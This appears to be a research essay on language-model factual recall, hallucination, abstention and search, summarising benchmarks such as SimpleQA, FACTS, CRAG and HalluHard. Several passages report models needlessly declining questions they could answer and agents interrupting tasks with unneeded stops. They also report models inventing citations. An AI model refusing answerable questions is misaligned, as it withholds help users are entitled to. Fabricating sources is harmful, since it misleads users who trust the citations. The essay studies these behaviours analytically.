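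Either model could send the questions it declines to a search tool, but this helps little if the model can't use the results well. MiniCPM5-1B would have to send nearly every question, so its value would depend on how well it searches and reads. The larger model's results on related skills are mixed. It scored 59% on a test of reasoning over long documents, close to the best of its small rivals, but passed only 1% of the tasks in a test built on professional documents.

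### The cost of needless refusals

A refusal is needless if the model would have answered correctly. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's caution lowered its share of right answers by 5.8 points, more than a quarter of those it could produce when told to guess. It also lowered the share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so the model avoided almost ten errors for each right answer it gave up. Nearly anyone would be better off with that tradeoff.

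Whether a model should decline questions it might get wrong depends on how hard the questions are, and SimpleQA's are unusually hard. If a model is right 95% of the time on everyday questions and declines a tenth of them at random, it loses 19 right answers for every error it avoids. It would lose fewer if it declined mainly the questions it was likely to get wrong, but closed-book tests with obscure questions can't measure how well a model does this on easy ones.

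On easier trivia, Moon's models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer. When the prompt included the line offering "I abstain", they answered only 9% on average, so they must have declined most of the questions they could have answered correctly. A strict threshold would justify some of those refusals, but they declined about as often when the threshold was only 50%.

Needlessly declining to answer from memory does much less harm when a model can search. Looking up something it already knew wastes a few seconds, whereas sending the user away without an answer fails the task. The case for a cautious model is therefore strongest when it has tools, and weakest when it works alone on questions it could mostly answer.

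### Long answers and agents

A low hallucination rate on a short quiz matters in practice only if the model shows the same caution in other kinds of work. That caution doesn't always carry over even from one quiz to another. Moon built an outside filter that let an answer through only if the model's own estimate that it was true, adjusted to match past results, exceeded the threshold. Moon tuned the filter on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and then applied it to another, PopQA, where it did worse at the 75% threshold than simply offering "I abstain". Moon also trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to decline according to the threshold, but adding one line to the prompt made it stop declining.

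Long answers pose another problem, because users often ask for things that models tend to invent, such as citations. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models, including some on subjects for which no correct source exists. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in post-trained models, by 48 points more than in models without post-training. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. When another version of the prompt allowed the models to abstain, they almost never did. A model that declines obscure quiz questions might still invent a court case when a user asks for three precedents.

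Long answers offer better ways to be honest than a flat refusal. A model writing a biography can leave out a birthday it isn't sure of, or say it is unsure of the year. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" misses such choices. A broader test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), includes questions about invented subjects, questions about events after the model's training and questions that lack necessary context, and measures restraint separately from calibration. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another.

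An agent can abstain by stopping to ask or by flagging a step as uncertain. Even a low rate of needless stops interrupts many long tasks. If an agent stops needlessly at 2% of the steps in a 50-step task, it will interrupt the user at least once in 64% of tasks. Too little caution is also a problem, since an unnoticed error rate of 2% per step would spoil the same share of tasks.

Whether an agent should guess also depends on the step. A coding agent that is 30% sure of a fix can often try it and run the tests, so declining to guess would be a mistake. An agent emailing a client a tax deadline can't take back a wrong date, so it should look the date up even if it is 90% sure.

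## Whether recall is separate from general ability

A recall score adds information beyond general ability only if recall depends on other things as well. If models that reason better always recalled more facts, a recall test would just measure general ability indirectly. The score can still be hard to interpret, because a model may miss a question when it never stored the fact, when it stored the fact but can't retrieve it, or when its training made it quick to decline.

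### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models from scratch on biographies of made-up people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so a model couldn't work out any of them from the others. The researchers therefore knew exactly how much information the text contained. If a fact has D equally likely values, storing it takes

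log₂ D bits.

There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each one took about 16 bits. All five facts together took about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold roughly four million of these biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters can store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined, which they put at under 14 billion bits.

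Real models fall short of this limit because their training text is less tidy. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, in varied wording, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like the site name on a web page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Two models of the same size can therefore hold very different numbers of facts.

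Some of the tested models were divided into 32 experts and used under 9% of their weights at a time. Ordinary models of the same total size stored only about 1.3 times as much factual knowledge, so the idle weights also stored facts.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) proposed that if facts take up parameters, the number of obscure facts a model knows should roughly indicate its size, even when its developer keeps that secret. Li, who works at Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions with the help of AI and sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity.

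Six models of increasing size defined the tiers. For example, a question went into tier 3 if Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answered it and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six missed. Many of the harder questions ask when a little-known institution opened, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

The first version, from April 2026, compared 89 open models of known size and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of size. The revised version covers 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicts recall better than the number of parameters active at a time, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment suggests.

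Some of this pattern comes from how Li built the test. Among the models used to set the difficulty tiers, if a smaller one answered a question correctly and a larger one missed it, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidate questions, all of which counted against the trend.

However, tests without this filter show a similar pattern. Li also compared size with published SimpleQA scores for ten open models, and size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models predict the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. A measure based on their accuracy accounted for 95% of the variation in size among 19 models. So size and memory are linked, though Li's test probably exaggerates how closely.

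### What an outside check changed

Li's April version also estimated the sizes of closed models, putting OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revision, reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

One problem was an undisclosed scoring floor. The April version deducted points for wrong answers, and small models guess so often that they would have had negative scores on the hard tiers. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code set them to zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so each extra point at the top implied a bigger jump in size. A tenfold increase in size corresponded to about 15 points with the floor, and about 28 once the floor and the faulty questions were removed.

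The other problem was faulty questions. The two researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. They presented this as evidence that the estimates depend heavily on the scoring method, not as GPT-5.5's true size.

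Li's revision dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which also makes the floor irrelevant, and removed 89 faulty questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Three defensible or nearly defensible methods have now given estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion for the same model. The test can show that GPT-5.5 recalls far more obscure facts than a 30-billion-parameter model, but not how large GPT-5.5 is.

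Without a penalty, the estimates also depend on how readily a model declines. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 890 billion parameters, while the estimate for the later Opus 4.8 is about 240 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the whole test and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Sonnet 4 may well have stored as many facts as 3.7 Sonnet, but we can't tell from its score.

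### Recall stood still while other skills improved

The outside check supported one of Li's findings, that among open models of the same size, recall of rare facts did not improve from 2023 to April 2026, although scores on other tests did. The result held when the two researchers accounted for differences between developers and model families, and when they excluded the open models used to define the tiers. Li's revision extends the period to June 2026.

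The table compares recall tests with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice exams covering many subjects, and with GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test.

| Test | Open models compared | Variation accounted for by size | Monthly change at a fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 91% | +0.1 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.6 |
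| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +2.0 |

New models typically do far better on science questions than old models of the same size but recall about as many rare facts. This is the best evidence that recall is partly separate from general ability, because if they were the same thing, better training would have raised both.

Li goes further and argues that developers can't compress factual knowledge the way they compress reasoning. The capacity experiments support some kind of limit, since a random birth date takes 16 bits to store however capable the model is. But a flat trend doesn't show that models have reached that limit, because developers may have put their effort into mathematics and programming instead. The junk-text experiment suggests that better-prepared data could leave room for many more useful facts.

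The trend may not be completely flat either. Li's main estimate is a gain of 0.13 points a month, and the upper end of the margin of error is 0.33. A gain of 0.33 points a month is about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from being 1.8 times larger. That is still far slower than progress on reasoning tests, where a common estimate is that the model size needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months.

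A recent pair of DeepSeek releases fits Li's account. V4.1-Flash roughly matches the much larger V4-Pro on world knowledge overall, but recalls fewer of the obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports scores before final training of 30.1 for V4-Flash, 42.3 for V4.1-Flash and 55.2 for V4-Pro. Interpolating between the two older models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, gives about 40 for a model with V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main parameters, or 44 if its Engram memory is included. V4.1-Flash's score falls between these estimates, so it recalls about as much as its size would suggest.

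In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about which sources disagree. For instance, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. A model gets full marks only if it gives both answers. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 397-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, full marks rose from 2% to 32% of questions, and complete failures fell from 81% to 9%. But the newer Qwen3.6, at 27 billion parameters, got full marks on only 10% of questions, compared with 19% for the Qwen3.5 model of the same size. Complete failures rose only from 25% to 28%, so the newer model was mainly less likely to give the second answer.

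### Small models that reason well

By early 2025, one model could be better than another at reasoning but much worse at recall. In OpenAI's published results, its small reasoning model o3-mini did better at competition mathematics than GPT-4.5, a very large model that didn't reason before answering. But o3-mini got 13.4% on SimpleQA, while GPT-4.5 got 62.5%.

DeepSeek's V4 models are a 2026 example of recall differing more than reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, at its highest thinking setting, is comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tests. It can also roughly match the V4-Pro model on reasoning, but before final training it scored 25 points lower than V4-Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall.

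The small VibeThinker models are weaker evidence that recall is separate from general ability than they seem. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter version was 20 to 40 points behind leading models on GPQA, despite strong mathematics, and suggests that its size limited its knowledge. Xu and colleagues explain the 3-billion-parameter version's smaller gap the same way. But GPQA scores have been rising by about two points a month for models of a fixed size, while recall of rare facts has hardly improved. GPQA must therefore measure much besides stored facts, and SimpleQA would be a cleaner test of whether the models' size limited their knowledge.

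### Facts that models store but can't recall

Li's test scores every missed question the same way, so it doesn't distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it fails to recall. In a Google study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They built a test, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia and gave it to 13 models. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

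To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers give it the 100 or so words of Wikipedia text that precede the answer and ask it to continue. This recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. A second version replaces the final sentence with a question, because chatbots don't always continue a text as expected. The model produces eight answers to each version with thinking switched off. If more than half of the gradable answers to either version are correct, the fact counts as encoded.

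To test recall, the researchers remove the Wikipedia text and ask four plain questions. Two ask, in different words, where Oasis played their first gig. The other two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They count a model as knowing the fact only if it answers all four correctly more than half the time.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google's summary of the study, that future gains may come more from better use of what models already store than from bigger models or more data.

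The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro did on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The two recall rows cover only facts the model had encoded.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Models were nearly as likely to have stored less popular facts as popular ones, but had much more trouble recalling them. Reversing a question also made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed it. But when models could choose from several answers, they did about as well or better on reversed questions, so they had evidently stored the connection even though they couldn't always produce it.

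The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it would on an ordinary quiz. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four recall tests. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each recall test would pass all four only 72% of the time. SimpleQA asks each question in one form, so fewer of its failures will come from having to pass several tests. But some gap remains, since GPT-5 missed about 17% of its encoded facts even when the questions followed the original order.

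The Wikipedia text could also help a model guess. For example, a hundred words about a Manchester band narrow down the likely venues. Calderon and colleagues left out facts that seemed guessable and switched off thinking so that the model couldn't reason its way to an answer. Some correct guesses may remain, so 95–98% is probably a slight overestimate.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking can help a model answer questions like the one about Oasis, even though such questions require no calculation or chain of deductions. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't encoded, it succeeded at most 20% of the time. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. They also checked whether thinking just produces more varied guesses, one of which happens to be right,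 but found that models trained to reason gave the correct answer more consistently when they thought.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms behind this. One is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer lets it do more calculation. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Although this text contained no information, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Repeating the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, the benefit shrank.

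The other mechanism is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. A model asked for a venue might first list the band's home town, its members and the year it formed. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, as measured by whether any of several attempts was right.

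The second mechanism can also lead to wrong answers. When the reasoning contained an invented fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong. For example, a model that first places a band in the wrong city may then name one of that city's clubs.

This may be why thinking does little for very small models. They have fewer related facts to draw on, and more of the facts they list are likely to be wrong. In tests by Pan and colleagues, thinking raised the share of full marks by up to 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. It lowered the share for the two smallest models, but by less than one point, which could be noise.

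Training affects recall as well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can by default. Telling them to think step by step helped, although they don't need that instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also helped them recall more of what they had stored. So a developer can raise a model's closed-book score without giving it new facts.

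What a model stores depends mostly on its size and training text, but retrieving facts depends partly on the same thinking that helps with mathematics. Recall is therefore less separate from general ability than the trend at a fixed size suggests.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Li treats missing facts as a sign that a model is too small, while Calderon and colleagues find that the best models have stored nearly everything but can't recall all of it. Most of this apparent conflict arises because they tested facts that differ in rarity.

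Every WikiProfile fact is in Wikipedia, which developers favour as training text and other websites copy. Many of Li's hardest questions concern little-known computer scientists (the median in tier 7 has 325 citations), whose names probably appear on far fewer pages. GPT-5 encoded more than 95% of the WikiProfile facts but correctly answered only 44% of Li's tier 6 questions. On tier 7, the best models got 22–28% right, and Li suspects that some correct answers were lucky guesses.

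The effect of thinking varies with how rare a fact is, which fits this explanation. In Li's test, thinking added an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, with the largest gains on the medium-hard tiers 3 and 4 and none on tier 7. If thinking mainly helps models recall stored facts, they have probably stored many of the tier 3 and 4 facts they miss, but few of those in tier 7.

Model size also matters in both studies. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of WikiProfile facts it failed to store fell from 85% to 23%. Recall failures became more common over the same range, because a model can't fail to recall a fact in this sense until it has stored that fact. The finding that nearly everything is stored applies only to the largest models.

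Limited capacity probably doesn't fully explain why the 27-billion-parameter Gemma failed to store almost a quarter of the Wikipedia facts. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 54 billion bits, about four times Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks together. Many of the missing facts probably appeared too few times in its training data, or other text took up much of its capacity.

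Disagreement remains about moderately rare facts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro answered 16.5% of Li's tier 6 questions without thinking and 46.4% with it. Part of the gain may come from declining less often, but so large a jump suggests that the model had stored many tier 6 facts it couldn't recall without thinking. If so, Li's scores without thinking underestimate how much models have stored, and the flat trend over time may partly reflect a lack of progress in recall.

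Neither study measures rarity directly, because outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in a company's training data. Calderon and colleagues use page views, which show how popular a subject is, but a popular subject can have obscure details. Li found that models knew the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time and their founding or opening years 47%. Towns' founding dates were harder than the towns' fame would suggest, probably because few pages about a town mention its founding. SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities are of this kind.

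WikiProfile's results probably apply better to SimpleQA, where most questions have a Wikipedia source, than to AA-Omniscience, which draws on legal texts, software manuals and other specialist documents. Researchers could check this by running WikiProfile's completion test on AA-Omniscience's questions, giving a model the source document up to the answer. If leading models completed most of the passages correctly, developers could raise the models' scores through better training in recall. If not, the models would need more exposure to such documents, and perhaps more parameters to store their contents.

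## Whether search makes up for missing knowledge

Search may let a model find facts that it never stored or can't recall. Researchers have measured how much this helps by testing models with and without search. On short questions, search closes most of the gap between models that recall many facts and models that recall few. It helps less with questions that take several steps and with long answers that have to cite their sources.

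### Short questions with one answer

*Chinese SimpleQA* has 3,000 short questions in Chinese on 99 subtopics, from Chinese culture to natural science. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, had 41 models answer from memory alone. They also connected some of the models to a retrieval system that used Google search. The table shows the F-scores of seven models.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
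|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 57.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.1 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.3 | 72.5 |

Retrieval cut the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 42.4 points to 9.3. Qwen2.5-3B with retrieval also beat GPT-4o without it by almost 13 points. This strongly supports Karpathy's premise that text in the prompt helps a model more than text in its training data.

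Apart from one tie, though, the models ranked in the same order with retrieval as without it. The larger models may have used memory to fill gaps in the search results, or they may just read better. With retrieval, five of the seven models scored within three points of each other, which suggests that the search results, the reference answers or the grader limited their scores.

Search works well for short questions because they name their subject, so the words of the question make a good query. The answer is a name, date or number that some page states outright, so the model only has to find it and copy it, and one page is usually enough.

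The way researchers choose the questions makes search look even better. *Chinese SimpleQA* checked each draft answer with a retrieval system and deleted the question if the results contradicted the answer. People then looked up the answers with search engines and had to supply at least two supporting pages, so a question that search couldn't answer was unlikely to be included. The same is true of the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, for which Cheng and colleagues began with questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had used search to answer, with a Wikipedia page as support. People later corrected or discarded some of those answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could presumably still get most of the questions right with search. It got 63.2% right from memory.

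Some gaps in recall come from a model's training data, and search can fill these gaps well. ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k came last of 12 models on the English SimpleQA but second on the Chinese version. On questions about Chinese culture, its F-score was 61.8, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o. The facts GPT-4o lacked may not be obscure to people who read Chinese, and a search in Chinese would find many of them.

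Models that can browse have come close to solving the original SimpleQA. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites a score of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web. GPT-4o scored 38.2% from memory. GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1%, which leaves almost no room for improvement because about 3% of the questions are faulty. The scores with search may be slightly too high, because OpenAI published the answers and a browsing model could come across them.

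Search adds little when a subject is so well documented that models already know it. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, a test of long answers about such subjects, models in the GPT-5 family can reach an error rate of about 1% without browsing.

### Who decides when to search

A basic retrieval system runs a search for every question and gives the model the results. Chatbots and agents usually let the model decide whether to search. *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a set of short factual questions about safety, compared the two approaches.

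Models answered more accurately when the software fetched text for every question, and Qwen2.5-3B gained more than the 72-billion-parameter version. The gains were smaller than those on general knowledge. In the other arrangement, each model requested text only if it judged that it didn't understand the question clearly and accurately. This helped some models much more than others, and overall it worked considerably less well than fetching text every time.

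The researchers blame overconfidence, because the models requested text far less often than they gave wrong answers. Suppose a model would get half the questions wrong from memory but requests a search for only a fifth of all questions. Even if it searches only for questions it would have missed, and every search leads to a correct answer, it will still get 30% of the questions wrong.

These results support Jackson and colleagues' premise that models often fail to use a tool when they need it. They don't show that storing more facts is the remedy, since a developer can get a better result by having the software search every time. Searching every time also avoids the problem in *The Library Theorem*, where a model skipped its index and answered from memory, although a model can still ignore the retrieved text in its prompt.

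Fan and colleagues studied when models notice that they don't know something. They wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers, and others about real but little-known ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and struggled more with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure papers, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in a model's training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile.

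If the same thing happens when models decide whether to search, they will look up names they have never seen and answer from memory about names they half remember. Thinking before answering might help, but the results are mixed. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more questions when it thought first, especially about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

### When retrieval makes a model less careful

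Fetching text for every question can make a model's answers worse. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval systems, tested eight models with and without simple retrieval. The table shows five of them. CRAG's "truthfulness" score is the same as the net score.

| Model | Right: alone → with retrieval | Wrong: alone → with retrieval | Net score: alone → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5 → 35.9 | 13.5 → 28.2 | 20.0 → 7.7 |
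| Llama 3 70B | 32.3 → 35.6 | 28.9 → 31.1 | 3.4 → 4.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.8 → 33.6 | 27.0 → 44.4 | −6.2 → −10.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 16.4 | 78.4 → 83.1 | −63.6 → −66.7 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 9.4 → 27.5 | 8.7 → 36.5 | 0.7 → −9.0 |

With retrieval, all eight models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the net score fell for seven. GPT-4 Turbo declined 53% of the questions without retrieval and 36% with it. Its right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its wrong answers by 14.7, so about one in seven of the additional answers was right. A likely reason is that the fetched pages were related to the question but didn't contain the answer, and the model answered from them anyway.

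Giving a cautious model a search tool may help less than expected. The upper limit of 78% for Claude 4.5 Haiku with search on AA-Omniscience assumed that every search succeeds, and GPT-4 Turbo's result shows how far a real system can fall short of such a calculation. A model that declines to answer from memory and then searches must be willing to decline again if the pages it reads don't help.

*CRAG* also shows that weak models don't all catch up with search. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy lead over FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, shrank from 24.1 points to 8.4, but its lead over Llama 2 7B grew from 18.7 to 19.5. Both small models knew little, but FLAN-T5's training included a lot of practice answering questions from a supplied passage, which may explain why it made better use of the text. Karpathy's plan therefore requires a small model that is good at using supplied text, and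 small models differ a lot in how well they do this.

These models are old, and the retrieval was basic. Models released since then write their own queries, read the results and search again if needed.

### Questions that take several searches

The search part of the FACTS suite tests models that work this way. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models the same search engine, Brave, and let each model decide when to use it and what to search for. The test has 1,884 questions, most of which need more than one fact. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, and another asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The researchers made some questions harder by replacing a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for "John Lennon".

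Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 83.8%, well below the 95.1% that GPT-5 reached on SimpleQA with search. Errors are more likely when an answer depends on several facts. If a model finds a boxer's birth year correctly 95% of the time, it will get the sum of three boxers' birth years right only about 86% of the time.

The table compares four of the main models, each with a smaller or cheaper model from the same developer, on the closed-book questions and the search questions.

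| Models | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 mini | 55.8 / 16.0 | 77.7 / 67.9 | 4.3 / 4.0 |
| Grok 4 / Grok 4 Fast | 58.6 / 15.8 | 75.3 / 67.3 | 4.5 / 4.7 |
| o3 / o4-mini | 57.1 / 20.5 | 74.8 / 66.2 | 4.6 / 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 / 30.7 | 63.9 / 60.0 | 3.6 / 3.4 |

In every pair, the closed-book gap is at least four times the gap with search. The two tests use different questions, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, the pattern matches *Chinese SimpleQA*, even though these questions are harder and the models did their own searching. With search, a gap of 8 to 10 points remains in three of the four pairs. It could come from missing knowledge or weaker reasoning, because the smaller models usually have both.

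The last column shows that the small models made about as many searches as the large ones. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with more knowledge can save its tools for when it needs them, so the small models might be expected to search more. But on questions this hard, even the large models have to look up most of the facts. Perhaps the small models could have done better by searching more, but they declined to answer or gave a wrong answer instead.

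#### Do the rankings match?

Models' rankings on the closed-book and search parts of FACTS are only weakly related. The rank correlation between them, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.23, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (identical order). Gemini 2.5 Pro came second from memory and 13th with search, while GPT-5 mini came 14th from memory and seventh with search.

The correlation is uncertain because it covers only 15 models, and it depends heavily on the two Gemini 2.5 models. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. For some types of question, they had also dropped those that Gemini solved with search in an earlier check. This may have made the test unusually hard for the Gemini 2.5 models, which came 13th and last. Without them, the correlation rises to about 0.47. The four best models with search,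 Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and o3, were also among the five best from memory. Models that recall more facts may well search better too, but these results can't show how strong the relationship is.

The results support the view that search and reasoning can replace much of a model's memory, at least for questions with a short answer. Without search, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, got 51.5% of the questions right, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, got 20.5%. With search, they got 64.6% and 66.2%.

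#### How much of a search score is memory?

A model with a search tool can still answer from memory, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Cheng and colleagues point out that a question is certain to require search only if its answer is missing from the training data, and nobody can guarantee that for every model. They report that the Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it on the largest group of questions, in which a description replaces a name. Most of the score with search may therefore have come from facts the models already knew.

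The final filter removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, but a model with much better recall, such as Gemini 3 Pro, could probably answer some of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro made only 3.4 searches per question, fewer than most of the other models. It may have recalled one fact and looked up the next, or written better queries. To find out, researchers could run every model on the final questions without search and see how much of its score remained.

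#### Caution carries over

The closed-book test is a better guide to how often a model will decline a question when it can search. The rank correlation between the models' rates of declining on the two tests is about 0.79. All four Claude models often declined on both tests, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 rarely declined on either. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, declining 5% of the closed-book questions and 22% of the search questions.

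GPT-5 mini and o4-mini had similar accuracy both without search (16.0% and 20.5%) and with it (67.9% and 66.2%). But without search, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions and o4-mini only 11%. With search, GPT-5 mini declined 23% and got about 10% wrong, while o4-mini declined 7% and got about 27% wrong. Someone who couldn't check the answers would be much better off with GPT-5 mini.

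When GPT-5 mini answered, it was right 87.5% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 at 85.5%. This is good evidence that admitting ignorance matters most. A small model that knows few facts can be as reliable as a large one if it searches and declines to answer when the search fails, though it will answer fewer questions.

### Long answers with citations

People often want more from a model than a name or a number. HalluHard tests long answers in conversation. Fan and colleagues built it partly because SimpleQA had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test is prompted to cite a source for each factual claim.

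A judge, also a language model, then searches for each source, opens the full text and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA requires answers that don't change. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

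For programming, the judge checks for packages and functions that don't exist, such as a read_jsonl function in the Python library pandas. The programming rate is the share of replies with at least one such error, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the other fields.

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search. The table shows the percentage of claims or replies that failed.

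| Field | GPT-5.2 with thinking: alone → with search | Claude Opus 4.5: alone → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate of failed claims, but three in ten still failed. It cut GPT-5.2's rate by more than a quarter, a larger drop than the upgrade from GPT-5 had produced without search (from 64.8% to 53.8%). GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 without search but worse with it.

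Two of the rates went up slightly, for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, but neither increase is clearly more than chance. When Fan and colleagues changed how much GPT-5.2 reasoned without search, its rate in law varied between 25.7% and 33.5% and didn't fall steadily with more reasoning, so a change of two points means little. Still, search didn't help in either case. In law, it may add little because some of the questions are exam problems, such as whether a witness may repeat what a mechanic said about his travel plans, and the hard part is applying a familiar rule to the facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 improved by 12 points on the same kind of question.

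#### Why claims still fail with search

Search mostly eliminated invented references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support also fell, but remained much higher, at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

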